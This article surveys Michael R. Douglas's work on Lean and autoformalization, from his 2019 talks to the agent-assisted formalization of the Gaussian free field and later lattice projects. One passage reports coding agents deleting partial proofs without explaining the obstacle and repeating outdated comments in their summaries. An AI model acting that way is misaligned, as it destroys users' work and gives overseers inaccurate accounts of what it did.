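# Michael R. Douglas on Lean, formalization and autoformalization

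## Formal proof, Lean and Douglas's forecasts from 2019 to 2025

Formalization means writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. For decades people did this slowly, by hand, with programs called interactive theorem provers or proof assistants. AI systems now do much of the writing. The theoretical physicist Michael R. Douglas was forecasting such a change by 2019. According to *Michael R. Douglas*, his profile page at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), he did major work on string theory as a professor at Rutgers University, and in 2008 he became the first permanent member of Stony Brook's Simons Center for Geometry and Physics. He now works at CMSA on uses of machine learning in mathematical research.

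### What a theorem prover checks

An interactive theorem prover works much like a compiler. The user supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, and the prover either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Douglas uses Lean, now at version 4; Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are older systems of the same kind. The short program below follows an example in Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, but shortens the names.

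```lean
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass

noncomputable def energy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2

theorem energy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ energy p := by
  unfold energy
  have hm := p.mass_pos
  positivity
```

The first block defines a particle as a real number for the mass, a real number for the velocity, and a proof, called `mass_pos`, that the mass is greater than zero. A `Particle` can't be constructed without that proof. The second block defines the kinetic energy, ½mv². (The keyword `noncomputable` means that Lean won't generate runnable code for the definition.) The theorem then states that every particle's kinetic energy is at least zero.

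The proof begins after the word `by`, and Lean displays the goal `0 ≤ energy p`. The line `unfold energy` replaces `energy` with its definition, so the goal becomes `0 ≤ 1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2`. The next line makes the proof stored inside `p` available as `hm` and leaves the goal unchanged. `positivity` then proves that the product is at least zero, since one half is positive, the mass is positive by `hm`, and the square of a real number is never negative.

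Commands like `unfold` and `positivity`, called tactics, are a convenience for producing a proof term, which is a fully explicit logical object. A small core program called the kernel checks that term against the theorem. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking types, and it does so in the same way whether a person, a search procedure or a language model found the term.

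As Krippendorf and colleagues stress, the kernel's check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. If the 1/2 in the definition of kinetic energy were changed to 1/3, the theorem would still pass the check, although the formula would no longer be the kinetic energy. People still have to judge whether the definitions express the intended physics, and whether that physics describes the world. The trusted base of a formally checked result is everything a reader must believe in order to believe the result, from the kernel to the wording of the definitions.

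The example is short because it uses the real numbers and `positivity` from Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. On 24 September 2026, Mathlib held 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors. Its coverage matters because nobody can state a theorem in Lean until someone has defined the concepts in it. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) estimate that Mathlib grows by about 300,000 lines a year. A formal proof is about five times as long as an informal one, so by their reckoning several hundred active contributors were formalizing the equivalent of one textbook every two months.

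An axiom in Lean is a named statement that the user assumes without proof. Lean's reference manual lists three that ordinary mathematics relies on. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one. Users can add further axioms with one line of code each. Formalizers sometimes do this for known theorems that the library lacks, so that they can continue with the rest of a project. This is risky because anything can be proved from two axioms that contradict each other. For physical assumptions, Krippendorf and colleagues prefer to write the assumption into the theorem as a hypothesis, so that it can't compromise other theorems.

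The cruder `sorry` can be typed in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally, using a special axiom called `sorryAx` that should not appear in finished work. According to Lean's manual, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, so `sorryAx` will appear in the list even if the forgotten `sorry` is in another file.

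Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to turn ordinary mathematical text into checked code. Automated theorem proving is a narrower task, in which a program searches for a proof of a statement already in formal language. In a competition problem that Douglas has used as an illustration, two non-zero real numbers satisfy ab = a − b, and the student must choose a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab from five options. To formalize this problem, the translator has to recognize the underlying theorem, that the expression always equals 2, and keep the condition that the numbers are non-zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so without that condition a = b = 0 is a counterexample and the formal statement is false. This error would be noticed when no proof was found, but a mistranslation that happens to be provable could go unnoticed.

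### Physics and formal methods, 2019

In *Physics and Formal Methods*, a talk given on 28 May 2019 at the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences in Edinburgh, Douglas (2019) asked whether formalization could rest on something other than mathematical foundations. Physicists rarely begin from a rigorous definition of their theory, even where one exists, and string theory has no complete definition. They want to compare a model with measurements. Douglas called the link between the two an interpretation, which matches operations in the laboratory to operations in the mathematics. He proposed formalizing the interpretation, so that purely formal reasoning could settle whether a set of measurements fits a model or contradicts it.

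In his deliberately old-fashioned test case, observers move about on the earth's surface with a clock and a sextant and record the positions of celestial bodies to some precision. The task is to show rigorously whether their observations are compatible with Newton's theory. Besides Newton's equations, a formalizer would need models of the earth (a rotating sphere, say), the observers' paths, the behavior of light and the errors in each reading. All of these can be made precise. Douglas added that Newton's equations could be defined much more weakly than in standard mathematics, since the argument uses them in such a restricted way.

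The other main example from physics involved a real mistake. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and g − 2 measures a small correction to its magnetism that experimenters and theorists both know to very high precision. By Douglas's account, theory and experiment disagreed by three standard deviations between 1996 and 2001, which prompted much speculation about new physics. The cause was a sign error in a theoretical term called hadronic light-by-light scattering, most of which comes from the exchange of a pion or a similar particle. In late 2001 a new calculation, *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, found that the pion's contribution had about the same size as before but the opposite sign.

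In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita then traced their own error to FORM, a program for algebraic manipulation. The calculation uses the ε-tensor, an array of numbers that changes sign whenever two of its four indices are swapped. Contracting two copies of it with the spacetime metric normally gives 4! × (−1) = −24, where the minus sign appears because time enters the metric with the opposite sign from the three directions of space. FORM defines its tensor so that the result is +24 whatever the metric, which Hayakawa and Kinoshita had overlooked. A second group also had the sign wrong, even though its members had computed the term twice independently and compared the results, as Bijnens recalled in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*.

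Douglas said it was not clear to him whether formal verification would have caught the mistake, "but perhaps the answer is yes". He attributed the mistake to physicists combining results from different subtheories without noticing a difference in conventions, and he suspected that only a large formalization covering the whole problem would have exposed it. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's account suggests that a smaller formalization might have been enough, at least in their case. Their error arose inside the calculation of one contribution, and the value of the contraction is a small theorem that a prover can check. Anyone who had defined the tensor in the usual way and then tried to import FORM's rule would have found a contradiction between −24 and +24. Douglas's worry still applies to the calculation of g − 2 as a whole, which draws on phenomenological models that have no common rigorous foundation.

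Douglas ended the talk by wishing for a "Wikipedia of computational mathematics" that physicists could build on. None existed, so he said someone should start one, although nobody yet knew how.

### "How will we do mathematics in 2030?"

From 2019 to 2021 Douglas gave a broader talk to about 30 physics and mathematics departments and laboratories. The version for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on 30 September 2021 was titled *How will we do mathematics in 2030?* (Douglas 2021). In it, he illustrated the state of the art with the fundamental theorem of algebra (every nonconstant polynomial has a complex root). Stating the theorem in Lean took one readable line. The proof took about 100 lines of what Douglas called "computerese", full of procedural commands that were tricky to get right.

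One response was Formal Abstracts, a project begun by Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing. It would record the main results of papers in formal language without requiring proofs. Douglas relayed a rough estimate that the underlying library would need 50,000 definitions on 10,000 pages, and thought the system could be running in less than five years.

Machine learning was the other hope. Systems trained on libraries of existing proofs could prove about 75% of similar theorems held back for testing, up from 50% two years earlier. Autoformalization was in "very early days". Researchers had no large collection of matching informal and formal texts to train a translator on, so they turned formal proofs into prose instead. Douglas saw a deeper obstacle, which was that mathematical papers are almost never self-contained. A translation makes little sense until the concepts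 it refers to have formal definitions, and many of those concepts are defined in other papers.

Douglas said he did not think there were very clear predictions to make for 2030, but he predicted that AI would make theorem provers much easier to use. They would have roughly the status that computer algebra had in 2021, with some people relying on them and many using them perhaps once a month. Introductory courses in theorem proving would be common for advanced undergraduates. There would be a large database of formal mathematics, with people perhaps shaping its organization and machines doing most of the formalization. Searching by mathematical meaning would be a standard part of reading the literature and would have revealed at least one nontrivial connection between fields.

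Douglas gave no date when he considered whether computers would have proved a major result by themselves by 2030. He expected computer-aided discoveries to remain similar to existing ones, such as solutions to intricate problems found by combinatorial search. But he said that breakthroughs in general reasoning "may happen soon", and that their full consequences would take around ten years to arrive, as in Go, where a new search method in 2006 led to AlphaGo in 2016. In 2026 Douglas and colleagues summarized these talks as consistently predicting that the practical difficulty of theorem proving and the gaps in its libraries would be largely solved by 2030. That summary is fair, though it is firmer than the talks, in which he hedged his predictions.

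In January 2023 Douglas gave a seminar at the CMSA, *AI and Theorem Proving*, in which he surveyed Lean and the use of large language models to improve it. He hoped to start a discussion of projects that the center could take on.

### March 2025 and the chess analogy

Two years later, in a talk at Harvard on 11 March, *AI in math and theoretical physics*, Douglas (2025) listed an easy-to-use theorem prover among longstanding goals not yet reached, along with AI research assistants, really good mathematical search engines and autonomous mathematical discovery. Mathlib had grown to about 1.7 million lines and hundreds of mathematicians used Lean, but becoming proficient took about a year and the proofs were hard to read. Provers were far less popular than computer algebra. There had therefore been little visible progress on the part of the 2030 forecast that concerned ordinary users.

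Douglas expected this to change quickly, by analogy with chess. Chess computers went from low master strength to superhuman between 1994 and 2004, and he inferred that research in the mathematical sciences would see a similar transition between 2025 and 2035.

Chess players are ranked by Elo rating. By Douglas's figures, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 95% of the time instead of 50%. (The standard formula gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.) Ratings of chess programs on ordinary computers rose by a fairly steady 54 points a year. At that pace, a program gains 400 points in a little over seven years and climbs from 2200, the level of a master, to 2800, the level of the world's best players, in about eleven. Douglas and the economist Sergiy Verstyuk had combined AI benchmarks into a single index, converted success rates into points by the same 400-point rule, and found that AI had improved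 at roughly the same rate. AI might then climb 100 points, one step in the table of human chess ranks, every two years. Douglas matched the lowest rank in the table, candidate master, to a PhD student, but added a question mark.

His dated forecasts fit that arithmetic. He thought good AI assistants for mathematics were very possible by 2026 or 2027. He expected AI to have strong research ability five years later, and to match the greatest mathematicians of all time five years after that. "This is hard to believe, but there it is," he wrote.

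The forecast depends heavily on how benchmark scores are converted to ratings. An Elo rating comes from games against opponents, while a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so treating a rise from 50% to 95% as 400 points is a stipulation, and the slope depends on which benchmarks go into the index. The analogy also assumes that the pace holds for a decade and that such scores track the ability to do research, where much of the work is choosing the question. The dates also depend on the starting rank. If the match between candidate master and PhD student is off by 200 points, the dates move by about four years.

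Douglas himself pointed to a further weakness. Computers already played decent chess at the start of their climb, but in March 2025 he judged that they had not discovered any new mathematics on their own. He found it hard to believe that a computer would prove, say, the Riemann hypothesis if it could not make discoveries of its own, a doubt that events in 2026 made outdated. He had no trend in discovery to extrapolate, so he relied on the sudden leaps that language models had made at other unusual tasks. He guessed that they lacked something for discovery, "but maybe not much more".

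The same talk contains his plainest argument for joining language models to provers. A model that makes errors at a rate ε per step can manage arguments of about 1/ε steps without help. If the errors are independent, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a model that errs once in a hundred steps completes a hundred steps correctly only about 37% of the time. Mathematics depends on much longer chains of steps. A kernel that rejects each bad step removes this limit, provided the model can find a good step to replace it. Douglas thought that even a "supersmart AI mathematician" might use a theorem prover for the same reasons people do. He also listed what formal logic leaves out of a textbook: the motivation for a definition, a sense of which problems are hard, and the intuitive connections between distant subjects.

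By July 2025 Douglas was describing the effort to combine language models with formal proof as work under way. He told the Harvard Gazette that he hoped to "use the large language models to write the proof" in a form that a computer can check (*AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*, 2025). Coding assistants could not write Lean well enough for research at the start of 2025, but by March 2026 Douglas and three coauthors had used them to construct a free quantum field theory in Lean.

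## Formalizing quantum field theory with coding agents, July 2025 to August 2026

Douglas started the project in July 2025 with Sarah Hoback, a physicist at Harvard. Anna Mei, also a Harvard physicist, and Ron Nissim, a mathematician at MIT, joined them. The group wanted to find out whether coding agents (language models that write, run and correct code over many steps) could help formalize a long argument from mathematical physics in Lean. They chose the construction of the simplest quantum field theory, which mathematicians had understood for decades. They named the code OSforGFF, after the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms and the Gaussian free field.

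### The theorem

A scalar field assigns a number φ(x) to each point x of spacetime. It is free if its particles don't interact, and massive if their mass m is greater than zero. In the Euclidean version of the theory, which treats time as a fourth direction of space, physicists average over all possible fields, giving each the weight exp(−S[φ]). The action S[φ] = ½∫((∂φ)² + m²φ²) is large for fields that are large or vary rapidly. The usual formula multiplies this weight by a uniform measure on the infinite-dimensional space of fields. No such measure exists, so a rigorous construction has to obtain the probabilities another way.

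Ordinary functions won't do as fields either. The average of φ(x)φ(y) is a function K(x − y), called the covariance, which grows like 1/(4π²r²) as the distance r between the points shrinks. The average of φ(x)² would therefore be infinite. A typical field is instead a distribution, which has no value at a point but gives a number φ(f) when integrated against a smooth, rapidly decaying test function f. For the free field, φ(f) is a Gaussian random variable with mean zero and variance C(f,f) = ∬ f(x) K(x − y) f(y) dx dy. Since a Gaussian variable X with mean zero and variance σ² satisfies E[exp(iX)] = exp(−σ²/2), the measure μ has to satisfy

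∫ exp(iφ(f)) dμ(φ) = exp(−C(f,f)/2)

for every f. The right-hand side is the characteristic functional of the field.

Writing down that right-hand side does not establish that a measure μ exists. Minlos' theorem guarantees exactly one probability measure on distributions for a given functional χ if χ is continuous, χ(0) = 1, and χ is positive definite, meaning that the sum of cᵢc̄ⱼχ(fᵢ − fⱼ) is never negative for any finite choice of test functions fᵢ and complex numbers cᵢ. The theorem also requires the space of test functions to be nuclear, a strong kind of compactness that stops probability from escaping to infinity as the number of dimensions grows.

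A measure doesn't yet amount to a quantum theory. The mathematical physicists James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe gave five axioms that it should satisfy, a variant of those of Osterwalder and Schrader. With S(f) for the characteristic functional, they are:

- OS0, analyticity: S(z₁f₁ + … + zₙfₙ) is an analytic function of the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ.
- OS1, regularity: |S(f)| stays below an exponential bound set by the size of f.
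- OS2, Euclidean invariance: S(f) stays the same when f is shifted, rotated or reflected.
- OS3, reflection positivity: certain averages that pair a function of the field with its mirror image in time are never negative. Quantum mechanics needs this so that its states have non-negative norms.
- OS4, ergodicity: averaging over a long time gives the same result as averaging over all fields, which makes the vacuum unique.

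The proof of OS1 takes a few lines on paper. For a complex test function f = g + ih, |S(f)| = exp((C(h,h) − C(g,g))/2), which is at most exp(C(h,h)/2). In terms of momentum k, C(h,h) is the integral of |ĥ(k)|²/(k² + m²), where ĥ is the Fourier transform of h. The denominator is at least m², so |S(f)| ≤ exp(‖f‖²/2m²).

The group proved that the measure exists and satisfies all five axioms. *Osterwalder-Schrader Axioms for the Gaussian Free Field* (Cherkis, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), which documents the current code, states the four-dimensional result in Lean as `SatisfiesAllOS (μ_GFF 4 m)` for every real m > 0. Here `μ_GFF 4 m` is the measure for mass m in four dimensions, and `SatisfiesAllOS` bundles the axioms. Both names stand for long chains of definitions, which belong to the trusted base. The group did not formalize a separate theorem of Osterwalder and Schrader, which reconstructs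 a quantum theory in real time, with a Hilbert space and a Hamiltonian, from Euclidean data of this kind.

Mathlib influenced the choice of axioms. It covers measure theory and probability fairly well, but Douglas and colleagues found its theory of operators on Hilbert spaces too thin for the main alternatives. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit criticized this choice in his blog post *Formalization of QFT?* (2026). He wrote that nobody doubted the proof, and that most of the labor went into fitting the free field into a framework of probability measures that suits only scalar fields, not the gauge fields and fermions of real particle physics. Erhard Seiler, a specialist in the subject, replied that Woit had a point about the restrictive axioms, but that fermions as such were not the obstacle. Another commenter praised the group for a checkable proof of Minlos' theorem, which much of mathematics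 uses.

Woit's objection is a good reason not to read the paper's title, *Formalization of QFT*, too broadly. It matters less for the group's question, since a well-understood proof is good for testing new tools because people can recognize mistakes.

### Working backward from the axioms

Douglas and Hoback first wrote an informal outline of the concepts, axioms and proof strategies, which was sketchier than the published proofs. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate it into Lean. The resulting code was poor, but it was useful as a list of the definitions and theorems the project would need. Douglas and Hoback then wrote the basic definitions and the axioms that used them by hand. The definitions included the space of field configurations, the Euclidean group and the characteristic functional.

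From then on, coding agents wrote most of the code. The group began with GPT and Gemini in GitHub Copilot, connected to Lean through Lean-LSP MCP. They considered Claude Code, which arrived at the end of September, the biggest single improvement, and by the end of the project they mostly used it with the Opus 4.6 model.

The group built much of the proof by backward chaining. Someone asked an agent to prove an axiom or a lemma. If the agent got stuck, it proposed a simpler helper lemma that implied the original statement. People often hinted at the helper, but just as often the agent came up with a sensible one by itself. The group entered the helper in Lean as an axiom and listed it to prove later. They preferred an axiom to a `sorry` because it kept the agent working on the original problem. They then repeated the procedure on the helper.

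Anything built on a false helper lemma would be worthless, so the group checked each one before going on. Sometimes a numerical spot check was enough. More often they asked Gemini and GPT to review a lemma Claude had proposed, then passed the comments back to Claude. Claude was generally the best at writing code, while Gemini had a broader grasp of the mathematics and physics.

Later the group asked for helper lemmas general enough to appear in a textbook, stated without the project's own definitions. A lemma would refer to Euclidean space of any dimension d, for example, instead of the project's `SpaceTime`. This cut the number of false proposals and made the remaining ones easier to prove. One such lemma, used for OS4, concerns two integrable functions F and G on a d-dimensional space that both decay at least as fast as 1/(1 + |y|)ᴺ, with N greater than d. It states that their convolution,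 the integral of F(y)G(x − y) over y, decays at least as fast as a constant times 1/(1 + |x|)ᴺ. The proof splits the integral at |y| = |x|/2. Beyond that radius F is small, and within it x − y is longer than |x|/2, so G is small. The statement doesn't depend on quantum field theory, so a model can compare it with the many similar results in its training data.

### The covariance that could have been zero

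Several of the group's definitions turned out to be wrong, including early versions of the axioms. The most instructive mistake was in the covariance. Physicists define K(x − y) as the integral of exp(ik·(x − y))/(k² + m²) over all momenta k, up to a constant, and the group adopted this definition without questioning it. Soon after joining, Nissim noticed that the integral converges only conditionally.

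The exponential has absolute value 1, so absolute convergence would require the integral of 1/(k² + m²) to be finite. In four dimensions, a thin shell of radius k and thickness dk has volume 2π²k³ dk, so the shells up to a large radius Λ contribute about π²Λ², which grows without limit. The original integral has a finite value only because positive and negative contributions cancel, and that value depends on the order of summation.

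A physicist knows which order to use, but Mathlib defines the integral of any function that is not absolutely integrable as zero. The covariance would therefore be zero for every pair of points. C(f,f) would vanish, the characteristic functional would equal 1, and Minlos' theorem would give the measure that puts all the probability on the field φ = 0. The zero field satisfies the axioms, as Douglas and colleagues point out, so Lean could have accepted a correct proof about a theory whose field is always zero. The code now includes a separate proof that the correlations are not trivial.

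The group repaired the definition with the closed formula K(r) = (m/4π²r)K₁(mr), where K₁ is a modified Bessel function. Near r = 0, K(r) behaves like 1/(4π²r²), which is integrable because the volume of a thin shell shrinks like r³. They also began systematically checking that integrals converge absolutely, often with short Python programs that the agents wrote.

The issue came up again in the proof of reflection positivity. On paper, one integrates over the time component of k and swaps the order of the remaining integrals. The result is an integral of (π/ω)|∫ f(t,**k**) exp(−ωt) dt|² over the spatial momentum **k**, with ω = √(**k**² + m²), which can't be negative. But Fubini's theorem, which justifies the swap, requires absolute convergence, which fails here because the integral of 1/ω over three-dimensional momentum is infinite. The group replaced 1/(k² + m²) with the integral of exp(−s(k²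 + m²)) over s from 0 to infinity. The Gaussian factor makes everything converge absolutely, so the swap is allowed, and integrating over s at the end gives the same expression.

### Where the agents failed

The covariance was one example of a wider problem. When the group asked two models separately whether a proposed axiom was true, at least one usually flagged an outright falsehood. Axioms that were almost correct were harder to catch. A model might apply a result about matrices of complex numbers to matrices over a Grassmann algebra, whose elements anticommute, or treat a conditionally convergent integral as absolutely convergent. Explicit instructions didn't always help, because the model kept returning to the more familiar setting. The code could still compile despite these errors, since the types matched.

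Asking a model to translate the Lean back into English did not reliably expose such slips. Small unit tests worked better. After stating a definition or proving a lemma, the group used it to prove something else, even if the project didn't need the result. One such test was usually enough to reveal a mistake. For example, if the covariance had been zero, the group could not have proved that C(f,f) is positive for even one test function.

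Other failures wasted time without threatening the result. Agents abandoned hard proofs and deleted their partial work, until the group told them not to remove a sizable block of code without explaining the obstacle. The agents learned about the project largely from comments in the code, some of which described deleted lemmas or discarded strategies, and they repeated this outdated information in their summaries. They also wrote too much there about routine conversions between types and left out the main idea of a proof. On some theorems an agent worked for hours, adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. When a person suggested a clearer route, the agent could usually carry it out quickly.

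Douglas and colleagues expected many of these limits to be short-lived. In July 2025 they struggled to get anything nontrivial proved, but by about December proof was no longer the main difficulty. In February 2026 Claude Code proved Bochner's theorem, the finite-dimensional counterpart of Minlos' theorem, in two days and almost without help. That is stronger evidence of progress than a general impression, although Bochner's theorem has well-known proofs to follow. The group still found it hard to get reliable arguments from the agents that nobody had already worked out informally.

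### Three assumptions and a tenfold speed-up

Douglas announced the project on 9 February 2026 in *Formalization of quantum field theory*, a thread on the Lean community's forum (Douglas 2026). He described the formalization as complete except for three assumed theorems: Minlos' theorem, the nuclearity of the space of test functions, and Goursat's theorem, by which a complex-differentiable function has a power series. The group had planned to assume Minlos' theorem from the start. They had tried to prove the other two but were put off by the length of the proofs.

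On 26 February Matteo Cipollina, a contributor from outside the group, posted a version without any of the assumptions. He built the Gaussian measure from finite-dimensional ones with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which other Lean users had already formalized, so he didn't need the full Minlos theorem. By then Douglas had his own construction. The group's later releases prove Minlos' theorem and nuclearity, and use a different proof of OS0 that doesn't need Goursat.

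Cherkis and colleagues say version 3.2 (August 2026) has about 25,500 lines, with no added axioms and no `sorry`. It covers every dimension from two upward. The build fails if anyone introduces an axiom, leaves a proof unfinished or changes the statement of a main theorem.

Douglas also reported that the work had taken just over one person-year, "a roughly 10x speed-up over historical coding rates". Forum member Castedo Ellerman suspected that the figure came from counting lines of code, and objected that shorter code is generally better. Counting lines makes a needlessly long proof look like fast work. Douglas agreed that line counts are inaccurate for comparing code written by different methods and asked what would be better. Ellerman suggested describing which subtasks the assistants did well or badly, and the March paper contains such a description. The tenfold figure is best taken as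 the team's own rough estimate.

### "Merely true" code

The sharper dispute was over whether others could use the result. Within hours, Kim Morrison, a moderator of the forum, asked how the group planned to make its work reusable. Morrison wrote that projects like this one were already producing code that others couldn't build on, and that more AI would make the problem worse unless people planned how to get from "merely true" to useful. Morrison did not object to AI-generated proofs as such and thought the problem was very solvable.

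Moritz Doll, who offered to help move parts of the code into Mathlib, gave an example of how to make it reusable. The project had a lemma for turning real-valued test functions into complex-valued ones. Doll wanted a general lemma about composing test functions with a continuous linear map, which would include that conversion as a special case and be useful to anyone who works with such functions. Yoh Tanimoto raised a similar question about whether to define the Euclidean group as combinations of translations and rotations or as the maps that preserve distance. Later users will have to work with whichever definition a library adopts.

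Joseph Tooby-Smith, who leads the physics library PhysLean, argued this most forcefully. On 23 February he wrote that several people had raised the same concerns, in public and in private, and that design and integration are at least half the work of formalization. He wasn't convinced that the group understood how serious this was. He thought they should either fix the problems before publication or tell physicists about them, because Douglas was influential in that field.

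Douglas answered that the group was moving suitable parts of the code into Mathlib, but that he expected most of it to go through major rewrites and that it was too early to integrate it into larger libraries. He added that a preprint written for theoretical physicists was not the same as publication in a formalization journal. Hoback wrote that everyone agreed the code needed "a huge overhaul", but that releasing it early let others use the parts they needed and plan around the rewrite. She said the draft paper already stated these limitations, and Tooby-Smith replied that this met his concern about what physicists would be told.

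Later events gave both sides some support. Cipollina could remove the three assumptions within weeks because the unpolished code was public. In a second thread, *Upstreaming results from OSforGFF*, Tooby-Smith (2026) and Cipollina began to plan which pieces to move into PhysLean. They immediately found a mismatch: PhysLean uses the Minkowski spacetime of relativity, while the project uses Euclidean spacetime. By August the group had rewritten much of the code for general dimension, set aside most of the original four-dimensional calculations, and collected the general mathematics in a separate folder, as Tooby-Smith had suggested in February. The first proof had left much of this design work undone, as the critics said.

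### Interacting fields in two dimensions

The next step up from a free field is a scalar field in two dimensions whose action includes a polynomial P(φ), such as φ⁴, so that its particles interact. Glimm, Jaffe, Edward Nelson and others constructed these theories around 1970. Douglas and collaborators (2026), in *pphi2*, are formalizing the construction. They define the theory on a finite grid, subtract the one quantity that diverges as the grid gets finer, and take the limit of zero spacing. On 21 July 2026 the results for three kinds of two-dimensional space stood as follows:

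| Space | Axioms established | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Torus (finite in both directions) | OS0–OS2 | none |
| Cylinder (infinite in time) | OS0–OS3 | 2 |
| Plane | OS0–OS4 | 5 |

The main goal is the plane, where the result is much weaker than the table may suggest. It assumes that the limiting measure exists, and four more assumptions carry properties over from the grid to the limit. Much of the difficulty of the original theorem lies in proving these assumptions. The torus result is more solid. For some weak coupling on the torus, the project also proves, without extra axioms, that the φ⁴ theory is interacting.

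The zero field was a problem here too. Until 13 July, the project's definition of a limiting measure was so loose that the measure concentrated on φ = 0 satisfied it, and an earlier existence proof had used that measure. After tightening the definition, the project assumed existence as an axiom instead of proving it. The day before, it had removed two other axioms because they were false as stated, though no proof had relied on them. After these corrections and two new proofs, 27 of the repository's own axioms remained.

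### Gauge theory on a lattice

Yang–Mills theory describes the gauge fields behind the strong nuclear force. In *lgt* (2026), Douglas and Rajasekaran formalize a version on a finite grid that wraps around at the edges, with an n × n unitary matrix on each link. A parameter β multiplies the action, and small β means strong coupling. The main theorem, complete since 4 May 2026, covers grids of any dimension d ≥ 2 with β below 1/(32n(d − 1)), which is 1/288 for 3 × 3 matrices in four dimensions.

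In this range, the correlation between two elementary squares of the grid falls off exponentially with the distance between them. The bound is a constant times exp(−m × distance), where m > 0 and neither m nor the constant depends on the size of the grid. Physicists call this a mass gap, because a lightest particle of mass m produces the same decay. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate checking program from the Lean developers confirmed the theorem's statement and replayed the proof through the kernel.

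Results of this kind were already known, and this one does not solve the Millennium problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize requires a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group, a nontrivial Yang–Mills theory exists in continuous four-dimensional space and has a mass gap. U(n) isn't simple, although the repository allows for other groups. The larger obstacle is that physicists expect to reach the continuum by making the grid finer while β grows without limit, whereas the theorem applies only when β is tiny. A different Lean proof, by OpenAI, addresses existence in the continuum. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that it had passed their tests.

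## The 2026 case for formally checking AI-written mathematics

The March 2026 paper on the free field also makes a general argument for formalization, on grounds that have little to do with quantum field theory. Douglas and colleagues divide it between their introduction and their closing section. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already generates results faster than any person can, and soon the bottleneck will be reading papers.
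2. The first step in understanding a paper is to be convinced that its arguments are correct, and checking them by hand is already slow.
3. The most successful AI systems are statistical and will make at least occasional errors, which ruin long chains of argument.
4. A computer can reliably certify that assumptions A, B and C imply consequences X, Y and Z.
5. Formalization is therefore a "partial answer". People still have to judge whether A, B and C were the right assumptions and whether X, Y and Z answer their questions.

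They assert nearly all of this in their own name, but they attribute the point about statistical errors to AI researchers who expect theorem proving to be central to artificial general intelligence. Douglas had made much the same point in his March 2025 talk.

The prediction about volume came true within seven months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, reports in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the site Proofs and Prompts, that OpenAI said its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. Even at a week per paper, one referee would need about 14 years to check them all. OpenAI soon retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. The overall error rate is unknown because nobody had read all 722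 papers, but the retractions show that occasional errors were still getting through.

### Six textbooks a year, or 600

Douglas and colleagues equated Mathlib's growth of 300,000 lines a year with one textbook every two months, or six a year. At five formal lines to one informal line, the six textbooks contain 60,000 lines of ordinary mathematics, so each has 10,000 lines, or 250 pages of 40 lines. They also estimated that formalization has historically taken about a week per page. At that pace, one textbook would take five person-years and six would take thirty, which is plausible for several hundred contributors who each give about a tenth of their time.

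They then wrote that even the present Lean community could formalize 600 textbooks a year. They don't derive this figure, which follows a mention of expMath, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that aims to accelerate pure mathematics "exponentially". Formalizing 600 textbooks a year would require a hundredfold speed-up, to 30 million lines a year. The tenfold gain they estimated for their own project would give 60 textbooks a year.

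The larger number soon seemed less far-fetched. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, whose Formal Abstracts project Douglas had discussed in 2021, calls autoformalization "a practical reality" and lists the milestones. In January, Josef Urban reported that AI had formalized large parts of Munkres's topology textbook in two weeks. About 23 such efforts in parallel would reach 600 a year. In May, a group at Meta formalized much of 26 textbooks, which would have taken more than four years at Mathlib's old pace.

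Faster writing does not speed up review, however. Mathlib requires code that people can read and that fits its overall organization, and about 2,300 proposed contributions were waiting for a reviewer in March. Douglas and colleagues doubted that one library could serve all of mathematics, and asked readers to imagine the *Annals of Mathematics* as the only refereed journal. They suggested building several specialized libraries on Mathlib. Another option they gave was for the community to agree on light but rigorous standards: shared definitions, conventions for connecting projects, and search tools that help newcomers find and adopt earlier choices. Independent projects could then build on one another without each passing a full human review.

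Specialized libraries did appear. Krippendorf and colleagues describe Physlib, which merges PhysLean with a quantum information library, and Tau Ceti, where AI contributors write the mathematics while people write the roadmaps and review criteria. By October Tau Ceti had more than 3 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million, according to Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The shared standards are the harder half of the proposal, because someone has to choose the common definitions, and Krippendorf and colleagues think AI is still worse at this than at writing proofs.

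### If informal reasoning became reliable

Douglas and colleagues raise an objection to their own case. An AI that can translate easily between informal and formal mathematics might one day reason informally without mistakes, which would make the formal version unnecessary. They concede that the evidence could support either view, since AI systems did well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with both formal and informal reasoning.

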